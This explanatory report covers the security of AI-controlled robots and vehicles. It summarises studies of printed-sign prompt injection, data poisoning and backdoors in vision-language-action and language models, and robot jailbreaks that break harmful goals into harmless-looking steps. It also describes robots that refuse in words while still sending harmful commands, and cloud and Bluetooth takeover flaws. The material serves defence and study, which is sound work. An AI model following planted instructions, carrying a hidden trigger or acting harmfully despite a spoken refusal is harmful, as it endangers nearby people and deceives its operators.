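A robot with a language model can read, so an attacker may be able to use plain words instead of an optimised pattern. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small robotic car whose model turns camera images into driving commands. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the right command was to stop. The attackers added a printed sign telling the car to go ahead.

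| Model | No sign | Sign on the blocking vehicle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The percentages are how often the model gave the dangerous command across photographs taken under different lighting and from different positions. In one case, GPT-4o's response warned that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe. Another test used a simulated drone that had to make an emergency landing. The drone chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but chose the roof covered in debris in 92% of runs when there was one.

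The search for a good sign resembles the search for a good patch, except that the attacker varies words and colours instead of individual pixels. It involves the same trade-off between success on the views used to make the sign and success on new images. In the drone task, signs made for a single view succeeded 84% of the time on that view but only 48% on new images, while signs made for many views succeeded 73% of the time on those views and 71% on new images. The wording mattered most, although better colours raised the success rate of well-chosen words from 26% to 73%. Against another language model on the same task, an ordinary adversarial patch succeeded only 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% when it covered 64%.

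Less carefully designed notes work less often. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 notes, placed one at a time in front of a robot arm that was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Across 5,670 trials, including a harmless control note, the attacks succeeded in 27.0% of cases with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that claimed official authority could fool all three models. When an attack succeeded, the model's explanation nearly always mentioned the note, but models also mentioned some notes and did not follow them. A model can therefore resist by overlooking the text or by reading it and refusing to follow it, but only refusal is useful in a robot that has to read signs.

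In this experiment the models only planned from photographs, and the arm never moved. The team ran each combination ten times with the models' randomness set to its minimum, so each model's result is better read as covering about 180 distinct situations than as 1,800 independent trials. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its much higher failure rate with Burbano's signs probably reflects both the optimised signs and the different task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

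A robot that takes spoken orders has the same problem, because its microphone also picks up visitors, televisions and announcements. Samarakoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions hidden in audio got past defences that checked only text. Openly persuading a robot to break its own rules is a different method, called a jailbreak.

Vision-language-action models can fail without any false words or signals. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) left the instruction unchanged and only rearranged objects. A robot told to clear a desk might find that the item it should remove now supports something heavy. The researchers built 143 types of scene, each in a safe version, a dangerous version and a control version that looked just as unusual but was harmless. Four vision-language-action models and one simpler control model produced a hazardous outcome in 83.4% of dangerous scenes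 on average, usually by repeating the movements that had worked in the safe version. For the dangerous versions, the researchers chose only scenes in which those movements would cause harm, so the figure doesn't predict how often a random rearrangement would be dangerous. The results show that accurate perception isn't enough to prevent harm if the model can't foresee what its action will do.

### From a false perception to a wrong movement

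Suppose a laser hides a patient's trolley from the hospital robot. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces the steps that would follow. The lidar software misses the trolley, and the mistake survives when the robot combines its lidar and camera data if lidar dominates. The planner then receives a list of objects without the trolley and chooses a path through the trolley, which the motion controller follows. According to the review, a collision depends on factors such as how continuously the attack works.

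According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), perception software rarely passes its uncertainty on to planning and control. The planner may receive a report that a corridor is clear when the evidence supports only "probably clear", so the robot doesn't slow down or look again.

Tracking over time can stop the error. If the robot detected the trolley before the attack began, its tracking software can keep treating the trolley as present. But this memory typically lasts three seconds at most, according to Wang and colleagues. A car at 60 km/h covers 50 metres in that time, so if an attack starts 70 metres from a pedestrian, the software could lose track of the pedestrian when the car is 20 metres away, which is its braking distance. A longer memory would help when an attack hides real objects, but it would also retain false ones for longer, as the calculation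 for traffic signs showed.

A robot can check its camera against a map, but only for things that don't move. If the camera reports the pharmacy where the map has the isolation room, the robot can stop and ask. The map can't show that the camera has missed a trolley. It also becomes misleading if the attacker has shifted the robot's estimate of its own position, because the robot then compares a correct reading of the door with the wrong place on the map.

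A second sensor works best when an attacker can't fool both sensors in the same way. A laser that hides a trolley from a robot's lidar may leave the camera image intact, and the robot can treat the conflict as a warning. A second sensor doesn't help against a printed instruction, because the paper is really there and every sensor will detect it. The robot also needs a rule for what to do when its sensor readings conflict. Stopping is usually reasonable in a corridor, but if the robot stops at every conflict, an attacker can block the corridor by causing one.

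### What do the defences gain, and what do they cost?

**Input checks** are meant to reject bad data before the machine acts on it. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that need to predict it. Others use pulse fingerprinting, a pattern in the pulses that lets the sensor recognise its own echoes. On two such lidars, Sato and colleagues found that an existing attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. Their improved attack, which uses partial knowledge of the lidar's scanning, removed at least 96%, though it was less reliable on the road at close range. Stronger fingerprints would either need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, or leave less power for measuring distance, which would shorten the sensor's range.

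Samarakoon and colleagues tested two defences against attacks that use printed text. One masked all writing in the image, and the other asked the same model, in a fresh session, whether the plan matched the original order. Both substantially reduced successful attacks, though by amounts that varied between models, and the models could still sort the fruit. But masking would stop the hospital robot from reading room numbers or a wet-floor warning, and questioning the model again takes time and computing power.

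**Sensor cross-checks** compare data from sources that an attacker is unlikely to control at the same time. Nagata and colleagues compare the movement calculated from lidar with the movement measured by inertial sensors. Inertial sensors detect acceleration and turning without relying on outside signals. If the two measurements differ too much, the robot discards the lidar position, relies on its motion sensors and restarts lidar positioning after the attack. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the method caught 97% of the errors that spoofing caused. The method needs no new hardware if the robot already has these sensors.

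A larger share of the alarms would be false in a hospital where attacks are rare. Motion sensors also drift, so the robot can't rely on them for long. The team found it hard to choose the best settings for an unknown route, but this is less of a problem for a robot that travels the same corridors every day than for a car.

**Adversarial training** puts attacks into the model's education. Instead of minimising the loss on ordinary images, the developer minimises the worst loss that an allowed change can cause:

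minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. In the two-door example, training would try to push the isolation room's score below zero by more than ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, so that no permitted change could make it positive. Searching for an attack at each training step slows training, and the resulting model may not resist larger changes or other kinds of attack. Burbano and colleagues left the effect of this training on their sign attacks to future work.

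EnvTrap tested a related approach, in which a separate model trained on examples of safe and dangerous scenes predicts what an action would cause and is used to block hazardous actions. This checker reduced hazardous outcomes by an average of 76.3 percentage points in simulation and 62.9 points on physical robots. It also helped in types of scene that were not in its training data. Success in the safe simulated scenes stayed above 77%, compared with 80% to 96% for the unprotected models, so the checker may make robots less reliable at ordinary tasks. The robot also has to run a second large model fast enough to stop an action before it starts.

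**Ranking instructions by source** is a defence against prompt injection. The maker's safety rules come first, then the hospital's policies, then the nurse's order, and text in the surroundings counts only as information. The simplest version is a standing instruction to the model to follow the operator and ignore commands in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues found that this also reduced attacks substantially, with almost no drawbacks. But the model has to apply the rule itself, and a persuasive note may get round it. Software outside the model can enforce the ranking more firmly, for example by accepting a new destination only from an identified member of staff.

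That is practical in a hospital, which knows who its nurses are, but much harder on a public road. Burbano and colleagues point out that a vehicle there may have to follow signs held by road workers it cannot identify. They argue that the machine should judge whether an instruction makes sense in its physical situation. For example, a sign telling a car to proceed should carry little weight when another vehicle is directly ahead, no matter who put the sign there.

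## How does poisoned data change a machine's behaviour?

Data poisoning changes what a model learns. The fault is then in every copy of the model and can survive later training, so one poisoned update could reach every hospital robot in a fleet. Stickers, lasers and planted notices instead mislead a model trained on clean data, and their effect stops when the attacker removes them.

### What the attacker may want

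Some attackers want a machine to work worse. Enough wrong labels in the hospital robot's training data would make it misread doors everywhere, and the maker would probably notice in routine tests. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage on a real robot arm by replacing the correct movements in some training recordings with random ones. The arm ran SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. With the altered recordings, the arm completed 69% to 79% of its normal trials, depending on the task, compared with 89% to 93% after clean training.

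Poisoning can also target a single case. The robot might identify every door correctly except the isolation room door on one ward, which it mistakes for the pharmacy door. The maker's tests would miss this unless they happened to include that door.

A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model passes every test that lacks the trigger. The robot would recognise the isolation room until someone put a yellow sticker on the door. Unlike an adversarial example, the sticker needs no optimised pattern, because the attacker has already trained the model to respond to it.

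### How an attacker chooses the poison

The attacker and the developer each solve an optimisation problem, one inside the other:

attacker: choose P, with at most k items, to minimise A(θ\*)

developer: θ\* = the θ that minimises the average loss on D and P together

D is the clean data, P is the poison and θ again stands for the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters. The attacker's problem contains the developer's ordinary training problem, because the attacker has to choose the poison while predicting how it will change the trained model. A measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For general damage, A falls as the model makes more mistakes. For an attack on a single case, A is the loss on that case, measured against the attacker's wrong answer. For a backdoor, A is the loss on inputs with the trigger, measured against the attacker's answer, plus the loss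 on normal inputs, measured against the right answer.

Suppose the robot's door model uses only two numbers, which are how green a door is, from 0 to 1, and whether it has a yellow sticker (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). Training averages the examples of each room, and the model assigns a new door to the room with the nearer average. The clean data contains isolation room doors with greenness 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and pharmacy doors with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all without stickers. The average greenness is 0.2 for isolation room doors and 0.8 for pharmacy doors, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 0.5.

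| Poison added, all labelled "pharmacy" | Boundary for doors without a sticker | Answer for an isolation room door at 0.45 | Mistakes on the six clean doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Isolation room | 0 |
| Four doors at 0 | 0.27 | Pharmacy | 1 |
| Two doors at 0.40 | 0.42 | Pharmacy | 0 |
| Two doors at 0.20, each with a sticker | 0.60 | Isolation room, or pharmacy if it has a sticker | 0 |

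Four extreme examples cause a mistake that the maker could find by testing the original doors. Two milder ones pull the pharmacy average from 0.80 down to 0.64, which moves the boundary just far enough for the model to class the door at 0.45 as a pharmacy. In the last row, only the pharmacy average includes any stickers, so the model answers "pharmacy" for any door with a sticker, however green it is.

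Properly testing one choice of poison on a real model requires retraining the whole model. Guo and colleagues avoided most of this work by testing candidate triggers on a substitute model after a twentieth of the full training. Triggers chosen with one model worked about equally well on others, so an attacker may not need to know which model the victim uses.

### Where the bad data gets in

**Web-scale datasets.** The hospital robot's vision and language models probably began as general models trained on material from the web. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) describes split-view poisoning, an attack on datasets that curators publish as lists of web addresses. Each developer downloads the images from those addresses some time after the curator saw them. If a website's domain has expired in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put something else at the old address. NSA estimates that an attacker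 can often buy enough expired domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60.

Frontrunning poisoning exploits snapshots taken at known times, such as the copy of its contents that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. An attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot gets the edits into the published copy, even if volunteers reverse them soon afterwards. NSA cites an analysis that estimated that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was open to this attack. Publishers can make the attack harder by copying pages in random order, or by freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

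**Purchased or shared demonstrations.** Robot training data is scarce because somebody usually has to operate a robot to produce it, so datasets can be small. Guo and colleagues used 100 recordings for each task, so poisoning 10% of them meant altering ten. Large shared collections carry a similar risk. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a few mislabelled recordings scattered through a massive dataset can teach a robot to associate an everyday object with a harmful movement.

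**Third-party base models.** A robot maker may download a base model that already contains a backdoor, then fine-tune the model on its own recordings. Clean fine-tuning weakens many backdoors, but *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed to survive it. The researchers measured how much fine-tuning changes each part of a model. The vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movement, so the researchers planted the backdoor only in the stable parts.

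The backdoor still scored 79.8% on real robot tasks after clean fine-tuning, while the earlier method in *BadVLA* (2025) scored 36.6%. The score combines how often the trigger causes failures with how well the model performs without it. In simulation, one fine-tuned model completed 95% of its tasks without the trigger and about 3% with it. Because this attacker controls the base model, the robot maker could check all its own recordings and find nothing wrong.

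**Data from the fleet.** An attacker who stages a scene in a hospital corridor to plant a backdoor must also make the model learn a wrong movement or label for that scene. The attacker might supply one by giving false corrections when the robot signals for help, by driving it remotely with a stolen login, or by altering recordings before the robot uploads them. If the maker labels recordings automatically, staging a scene that the software mislabels could be enough.

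The NSA comes closest to addressing this route when it calls for verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model. It also wants developers to protect that data as carefully as the original training data. In all the robot and driving experiments described below, researchers poisoned datasets they had prepared themselves, so the results don't show how practical it would be to poison a working fleet through its daily recordings.

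### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that larger language models were little safer from poisoning in their experiments, because an attack needed a nearly constant number of bad samples rather than a constant share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used more text for the larger ones.

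Souly and colleagues added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They also cite an estimate that someone could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset, by manipulating Wikipedia, which is more than a thousand times the poisoned share of the largest model's training text.

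A possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The result weakens a recommendation in NSA's sheet, published five months earlier, to add clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Clean training after the poisoning did reduce the effect of a different backdoor, which switched the model's language, but slowly and unevenly.

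Gibberish is an easy goal for an attacker, because almost any nonsense counts as success. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Their experiment shows that a small, fixed number of documents can link a trigger to a change in behaviour, but not that the same number could plant something more complicated, such as a habit of writing insecure code. The researchers also didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant.

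The team also fine-tuned an existing assistant model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. According to Anthropic's own account of the work, an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen material into a developer's dataset at all, rather than producing enough of it.

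Robot researchers usually report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) compares attacks that poison 2% of the training data with others that poison 20%. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) poisoned 10% to 40% of the data for driving agents, and found that higher rates worsened normal driving and made the attack easier to detect. It is unclear from these figures whether an attack that works with ten bad recordings among 100 would still work with ten among 10,000. Until someone tests this, a robot maker shouldn't assume that a tiny percentage is harmless, since 0.1% of a million recordings is still 1,000 recordings.

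### Backdoors in robots and driving models

Guo and colleagues used the robot arm's starting posture as the trigger, which a maintenance technician could set without placing anything in view. The poisoned recordings paired that posture with the reverse of the correct movements. Across five models and five real tasks, the arm failed in most triggered trials. However, the team gave no failure rate for an unpoisoned model starting from the same posture, so the unusual posture itself may have caused some of the failures. In simulation, two of the models failed in 43% to 46% of triggered trials on long tasks, no more often than without the trigger.

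In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a driving system in which one model predicts the next few video frames and a second model plans a path from that prediction. In the poisoned clips, an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet appears in four frames and is missing from the next four. The first model learned that such riders disappear. The second model, trained only on clean data, then planned to keep going. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when both the rider vanished from the prediction and the planned path was unsafe.

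Similar objects sometimes set off the same behaviour. A rider in blue did so in 24.6% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so a tester who tried many kinds of road user might find the backdoor by chance. The team compared planned paths with recorded scenes rather than driving a car, so the results aren't collision rates.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed for something harder, a trigger that makes a robot arm carry out a complete task chosen by the attacker. In the real-world test, an extra blue cup on the table was meant to make the arm pick up the cup and put it on a white plate, whatever its instructions. The team used two poisoned recordings for every 200 clean ones.

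| Experiment | Poisoned share | Result with the trigger | Effect on normal tasks | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, real arm | 10% | Task failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials | Success fell by at most 3.7 points | Data and starting posture |
| Shuai and colleagues, driving model | 2.5% | Attack succeeded in 70.0% of tests, against 12.5% without poisoning | Path accuracy did not fall | Data |
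| Shuai and colleagues, driving model | 5% | Attack succeeded in 86.2% of tests | Path accuracy did not fall | Data |
| Huang and colleagues, simulated arms | 1% | Arm completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials | Success fell by 3.8 points on average | Data and training |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm | About 1% | Arm completed the attacker's task in 57.5% of trials and failed its own in 90.0% | Success was 60.0%, against 62.5% | Data and training |

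Poisoned data can disrupt a robot's task more easily than it can make the robot carry out the attacker's task. At the same 1% rate, the original task usually failed under the best earlier method, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 15.5% of simulated trials on average. It typically moved towards the trigger object but then dropped it or put it in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues did better mainly by optimising the trigger's appearance, using full access to the model. Someone who only contributes recordings to another developer's dataset would usually lack that access.

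In *AttackVLA* (2025), a backdoor made another real arm complete the attacker's sequence of actions, such as throwing fried chicken in the bin, in 50% of trials. The poisoned models succeeded at 60% of normal tasks. With a backdoor like this, the hospital robot could take medicine to a place the attacker chose, rather than just fail to deliver it. The distinction between failing a task and following the attacker's plan matters less on a road, where a car that fails to avoid a rider can kill someone.

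### What do the integrity controls catch?

Most of the controls in NSA's sheet establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. A digital signature ties the hash to a secret key, so others can check who approved the file. Provenance records trace each item's origin and later changes. NSA recommends keeping them in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not delete them.

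| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Data of unknown origin and undocumented changes | Bad data from a known supplier |
| Hashes | Any change since someone calculated the hash, including a split-view substitution | Data that was already bad, or a file replaced together with its hash |
| Digital signatures | Replacement of the data and its hash by someone without the key | Bad data signed by the key's owner, or by a thief who has the key |
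| Trusted storage and computing | Unauthorised changes during storage or processing | Data that was bad on arrival |
| Checks before training | A database that fails its certificate check, and statistically unusual items | Poison that looks like normal data |

If the database fails its certificate check, the NSA advises developers to stop the training run and audit the whole database. It also recommends that each person who revises a dataset sign the new version with a digital signature designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

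A signature check asks a narrow question:

valid(data, signature, public key) = yes, if the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly this data

Signatures, ledgers and storage checks can show where data came from and whether it has changed, but not whether it is true. Suppose someone deliberately gives the hospital robot a false correction, telling it that the isolation room is the pharmacy. The robot signs the recording and uploads it. The maker's server confirms the signature, the ledger correctly names the robot and the time, and the file stays unchanged in storage. The recording passes every check, and the false label still enters the training data. The NSA similarly says that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin, give context but can't establish that the content is true.

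The same limit applies to base models. The NSA suggests asking developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, but a developer who hasn't discovered the poison could honestly sign that statement. Provenance records still help once someone discovers it, because the maker can use them to find everything else that came from the same robot or supplier, remove it and retrain.

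To catch data that was bad from the start, developers have to check its content. The NSA recommends anomaly detection and filtering before every round of training. Simple statistics might miss a well-made poisoned recording, but the poison in all three experiments contains a contradiction that a more specific check could look for. In Guo's experiment the arm moves the opposite way from its instruction, in Shuai's a rider vanishes between two frames, and in Huang's the arm picks up an object that nobody asked for.

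Guo's and Huang's teams tested other kinds of defence, which achieved little. Compressing images couldn't remove a trigger that was a posture. In one simulated test, further training on clean data reduced the success rate of Huang's attack from 86.4% to 73.4%, while the normal success rate fell from 95.2% to 90.2%.

NSA suggests using a picture and caption collected directly from the web only if the pair appears on many websites, since there is no trusted original to compare it against. A robot maker could similarly wait until several hospitals had sent in the same lesson before training on it. That would make poisoning from one hospital harder, but the robots would be slower to learn about a door or lift that only one hospital has.

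### Has anyone confirmed poisoning in a machine in service?

None of these studies, nor the NSA's sheet, reports a confirmed case of poisoning in a deployed robot or vehicle. The researchers poisoned models they had trained or adapted themselves, and the cost estimates for web datasets come from research into what attackers could do. The survey by Liu and colleagues counts published attacks, not incidents, so it doesn't show whether deployed machines have been poisoned.

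The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that none has happened, because a backdoor can stay hidden until someone presents the trigger. NSA suggests that abrupt changes in a model's performance are more likely to indicate an attack and gradual changes are more likely to indicate ordinary drift, but a well-made backdoor may cause neither.

Finding a planted behaviour in a robot wouldn't prove an attack either, and an investigator would still have to work out who put it there and why. Guo and colleagues propose that dataset owners use the same technique as a watermark, to show that somebody trained a model on their recordings. In their tests, the owner could pick the correct hidden posture from a set of candidates 97.3% of the time.

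## How are robots and vehicles taken over or misused?

An attacker can also misuse a machine whose training data is clean and whose sensors work properly. One way is to manipulate the model. For example, a visitor might use a jailbreak to make the hospital robot park across a fire exit, which its rules forbid. The other way is to bypass the model, for instance by using a stolen console password to drive the robot to the same exit. Making the model better at following its rules would help only against the first kind of attack.

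### Persuading the model

Researchers began publishing jailbreaks of robots in 2024. *BadRobot* (2024) tested malicious requests on simulated robots that ran on language models. Plain requests succeeded 25% of the time on average. Jailbreak prompts written for chatbots did worse, and one kind succeeded only 1% of the time. With these prompts, the model might accept the malicious request but then stop responding as a robot's controller. Three attacks designed for robots succeeded 83%, 66% and 65% of the time.

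*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) automated jailbreaking. An attacking language model rewrote each request over several rounds, and a separate check rejected versions that the robot couldn't carry out. The researchers tested the attack on a self-driving language model they had full knowledge of, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot they had partial knowledge of, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog they could only send requests to. The attack succeeded every time on all three, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, and the harmful actions included blocking emergency exits and deliberately hitting people. The robots used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old models, and the self-driving test used a language model without a car on the road.

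*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey from January 2026, notes that such attacks need a lot of computing and considerable access to the target. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, published two months later, describes an attack that needs much less access. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker could only give a robot orders in a public place and observe the surroundings beforehand. They used their own language model to turn a harmful goal into a series of ordinary-looking steps. The hospital robot, for example, might be told to go to the fire door, turn sideways and wait.

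The team measured two rates:

acceptance rate = requests that got past the safeguards ÷ all requests

execution rate = requests that had the intended physical result ÷ requests that got past the safeguards

Multiplying the acceptance rate by the execution rate gives the share of requests that end in harm. In a preliminary study, the team gave a simulated robot 100 malicious requests. When the requests were plainly worded, acceptance stayed below 55% and execution below 30%, so fewer than 17% ended in harm. When the researchers broke the same requests into harmless-looking steps by hand, acceptance rose sharply. Execution rose less and stayed well below acceptance, partly because some steps didn't suit the robot's surroundings. The finished attack therefore checks whether the robot can carry out each step. The team tested it in simulation and on a real robot arm. The paper's main claim, an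 attack success rate up to 53% higher than that of earlier methods, refers only to acceptance.

Newer robot models are vulnerable too. *JailWAM* (2026) tested attacks on world action models, which predict how a scene will change as well as how the robot should move. One such model, Cosmos-Policy, carried out fewer than 6% of harmful requests when they were worded plainly or used existing text attacks. Prompts developed against a different model raised this to 46.5% in simulation. An attacker may therefore be able to develop prompts on a freely available model and use them against a robot that runs another one.

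### Refusing in words and refusing to move

A robot with a language model typically produces a reply for the person and commands for the motion controller. Only the commands move the robot, but developers train chatbots mainly to give safe replies. The hospital robot could therefore say that it won't block the fire exit and still send the route to its controller. The *BadRobot* attack with the 66% success rate exploited this mismatch between replies and commands. With the chatbot jailbreaks, by contrast, a model could agree to a request without producing any usable commands. A tester who read only the replies would miss some dangerous behaviour and report some that never happened.

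Many vision-language-action models can't refuse orders, because they produce movements and no words. Karne and Balaji (2026) tested what this means for harmful orders in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. They gave a model called π0.5 five simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added a reason to each. Some reasons were harmless, while others implied a harmful purpose (such as making a dog sick), stated it as a fact or announced it outright. They also ran the same orders through three text filters (separate models that screen requests) and showed a sample to people.

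| Reason given for the task | Robot completed the task | Filters flagged the order | People judged the order harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 97.1% | 0% | 10% |
| Harm implied | 95.4% | 0% to 6% | 82% |
| Harm stated as fact | 96.6% | 0% to 33% | 96% |
| Harm announced outright | 95.4% | 92% to 98% | 100% |

The robot's success rate hardly changed with the reason given, and the filters mostly responded to blunt wording. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed all 560 runs that included a reason, even when the reason was harmless, but completed 19 of 20 runs without one. The extra sentence had confused the model, so these failures were not refusals and don't show that it was safer.

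Karne and Balaji had set the filters using ordinary chatbot conversations. When they used harmless robot instructions instead, most filters had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to catch half of the implied harm. At that rate, if the hospital robot received 200 orders a day, it would stop unnecessarily about 20 times. The experiment covered one simulated kitchen, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The model's inability to refuse is more general because it comes from the model's design.

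An attacker could leave out the reason for a command. "Take this trolley to the fire door" is the same sentence whether a porter or a saboteur says it, so a filter that checks only the words can't tell them apart. Karne and Balaji suggest that robot filters need to consider what an action will do. The EnvTrap checker partly does this by predicting the consequences of a movement, but that may not be enough if the harm depends on information the robot can't get, such as a fire drill planned for that afternoon.

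### Taking control around the model

An attacker who doesn't want to argue with the robot has four main alternatives:

- **Stolen credentials** let the attacker log in as a legitimate user. A credential can be a password or a token, which is a piece of data that software uses to prove who it is.
- **Weak wireless pairing** lets a stranger nearby pose as an owner setting up a new robot.
- **The maker's cloud** may control every customer's machines, so one missing check can expose all of them.
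- **The update channel** can give an attacker lasting control, because replaced software survives a restart.

Connected vehicles have similar weak points, as most of the attack scenarios in CISA's vehicle guide show. But the best-documented recent cases involve robots, and none of the three below began in the maker's update channel.

#### Ten weaknesses in a robot dog

In December 2025, researchers at Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong published *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of the Unitree Go2, a relatively cheap robot dog made in China. The analysis covers the robot's wireless connections, phone app, cloud service, AI model and hardware.

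| Part of the system | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Set-up and wireless connections | An encryption key shared by every robot; a predictable greeting between app and robot; an exposed Wi-Fi password; an app that doesn't verify which server it has reached; a weak factory-set administrator password |
| AI model | Safety rules that work in English but not in Chinese |
| App and cloud | A relay in the phone app that accepts forged commands; weak checks when someone claims a robot; weak checks when someone removes its owner |
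| Hardware port | Software that anyone with a cable can copy or replace |

Together, these weaknesses could let an attacker take over the robot, send it commands, extract data or permanently alter its software. Some require the attacker to be nearby, and the last requires physical access. Only one of the ten is in the AI model, and the researchers used it to produce insults and unsafe role-play. They did not demonstrate an effect on movement, but they argue, plausibly, that a similar bypass could affect movement in robots that take spoken orders.

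The paper recommends many repairs, such as giving each robot its own key, but reports no fix from Unitree and no harm to anyone. It describes all ten weaknesses as previously undocumented, although the shared key and the predictable greeting match a flaw that other researchers had made public in September.

#### A flaw that could spread between robots

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put Unitree robots on Wi-Fi, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027*, also credits Konstantin Severov. The flaw affected two four-legged and two humanoid models. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then attack other robots nearby on its own. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted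 a robot.

Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July, so they published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network in the meantime. IEEE Spectrum reports no malicious use of the flaw, although Makris worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing.

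A year later, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, reached the same result by a different route. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how he gained full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid over Bluetooth. The attack could spread to other G1s, though he tested it on only two robots in one room. It relied partly on Unitree's cloud, which would unlock a robot's secret key for any logged-in user, not just the robot's owner. Unitree fixed the cloud fault within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000 for his findings. The Bluetooth faults are in the robot's own software and will take longer to fix.

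#### Thousands of household robots

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that the token for his own vacuum gave him access to about 7,000 others. He said he could drive them, see and hear through their cameras and microphones, and produce floor plans of people's homes. During a demonstration for the reporter, his laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. By then, DJI had blocked remote driving and access to the cameras and microphones, but the floor plans were still available.

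DJI says that it found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February. The first update missed some servers. DJI told The Verge that the problem was resolved, but the demonstration about half an hour later showed that it was not. A separate flaw let Azdoufal watch his own vacuum's video without entering its security PIN. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI fixed that flaw by late February and paid a researcher $30,000 for a single discovery.

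In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. But it had earlier told The Verge that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions".

The DJI and Unitree clouds had a similar fault. A server should apply a two-part rule:

allow(user, robot) = yes, only if the user is genuine and has permission to use this robot

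Both companies checked the first part but not the second. Encryption wouldn't have helped, because it keeps outsiders from reading a message, and the server treated Azdoufal as a legitimate recipient. If the hospital robot's maker made the same mistake, an employee at one hospital could track deliveries at another without stealing a password.

### Demonstrations and recorded attacks

In July 2026, a US national security determination cited three of these cases as grounds for restricting imports of foreign-made robots. *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, lists them as the household robots, the 2025 Bluetooth flaw and an April 2025 report of a backdoor in robot dogs. *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a notice from the FCC, the US communications regulator, quotes the determination's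 warning that attackers could use robots' data "to remotely commandeer the robots".

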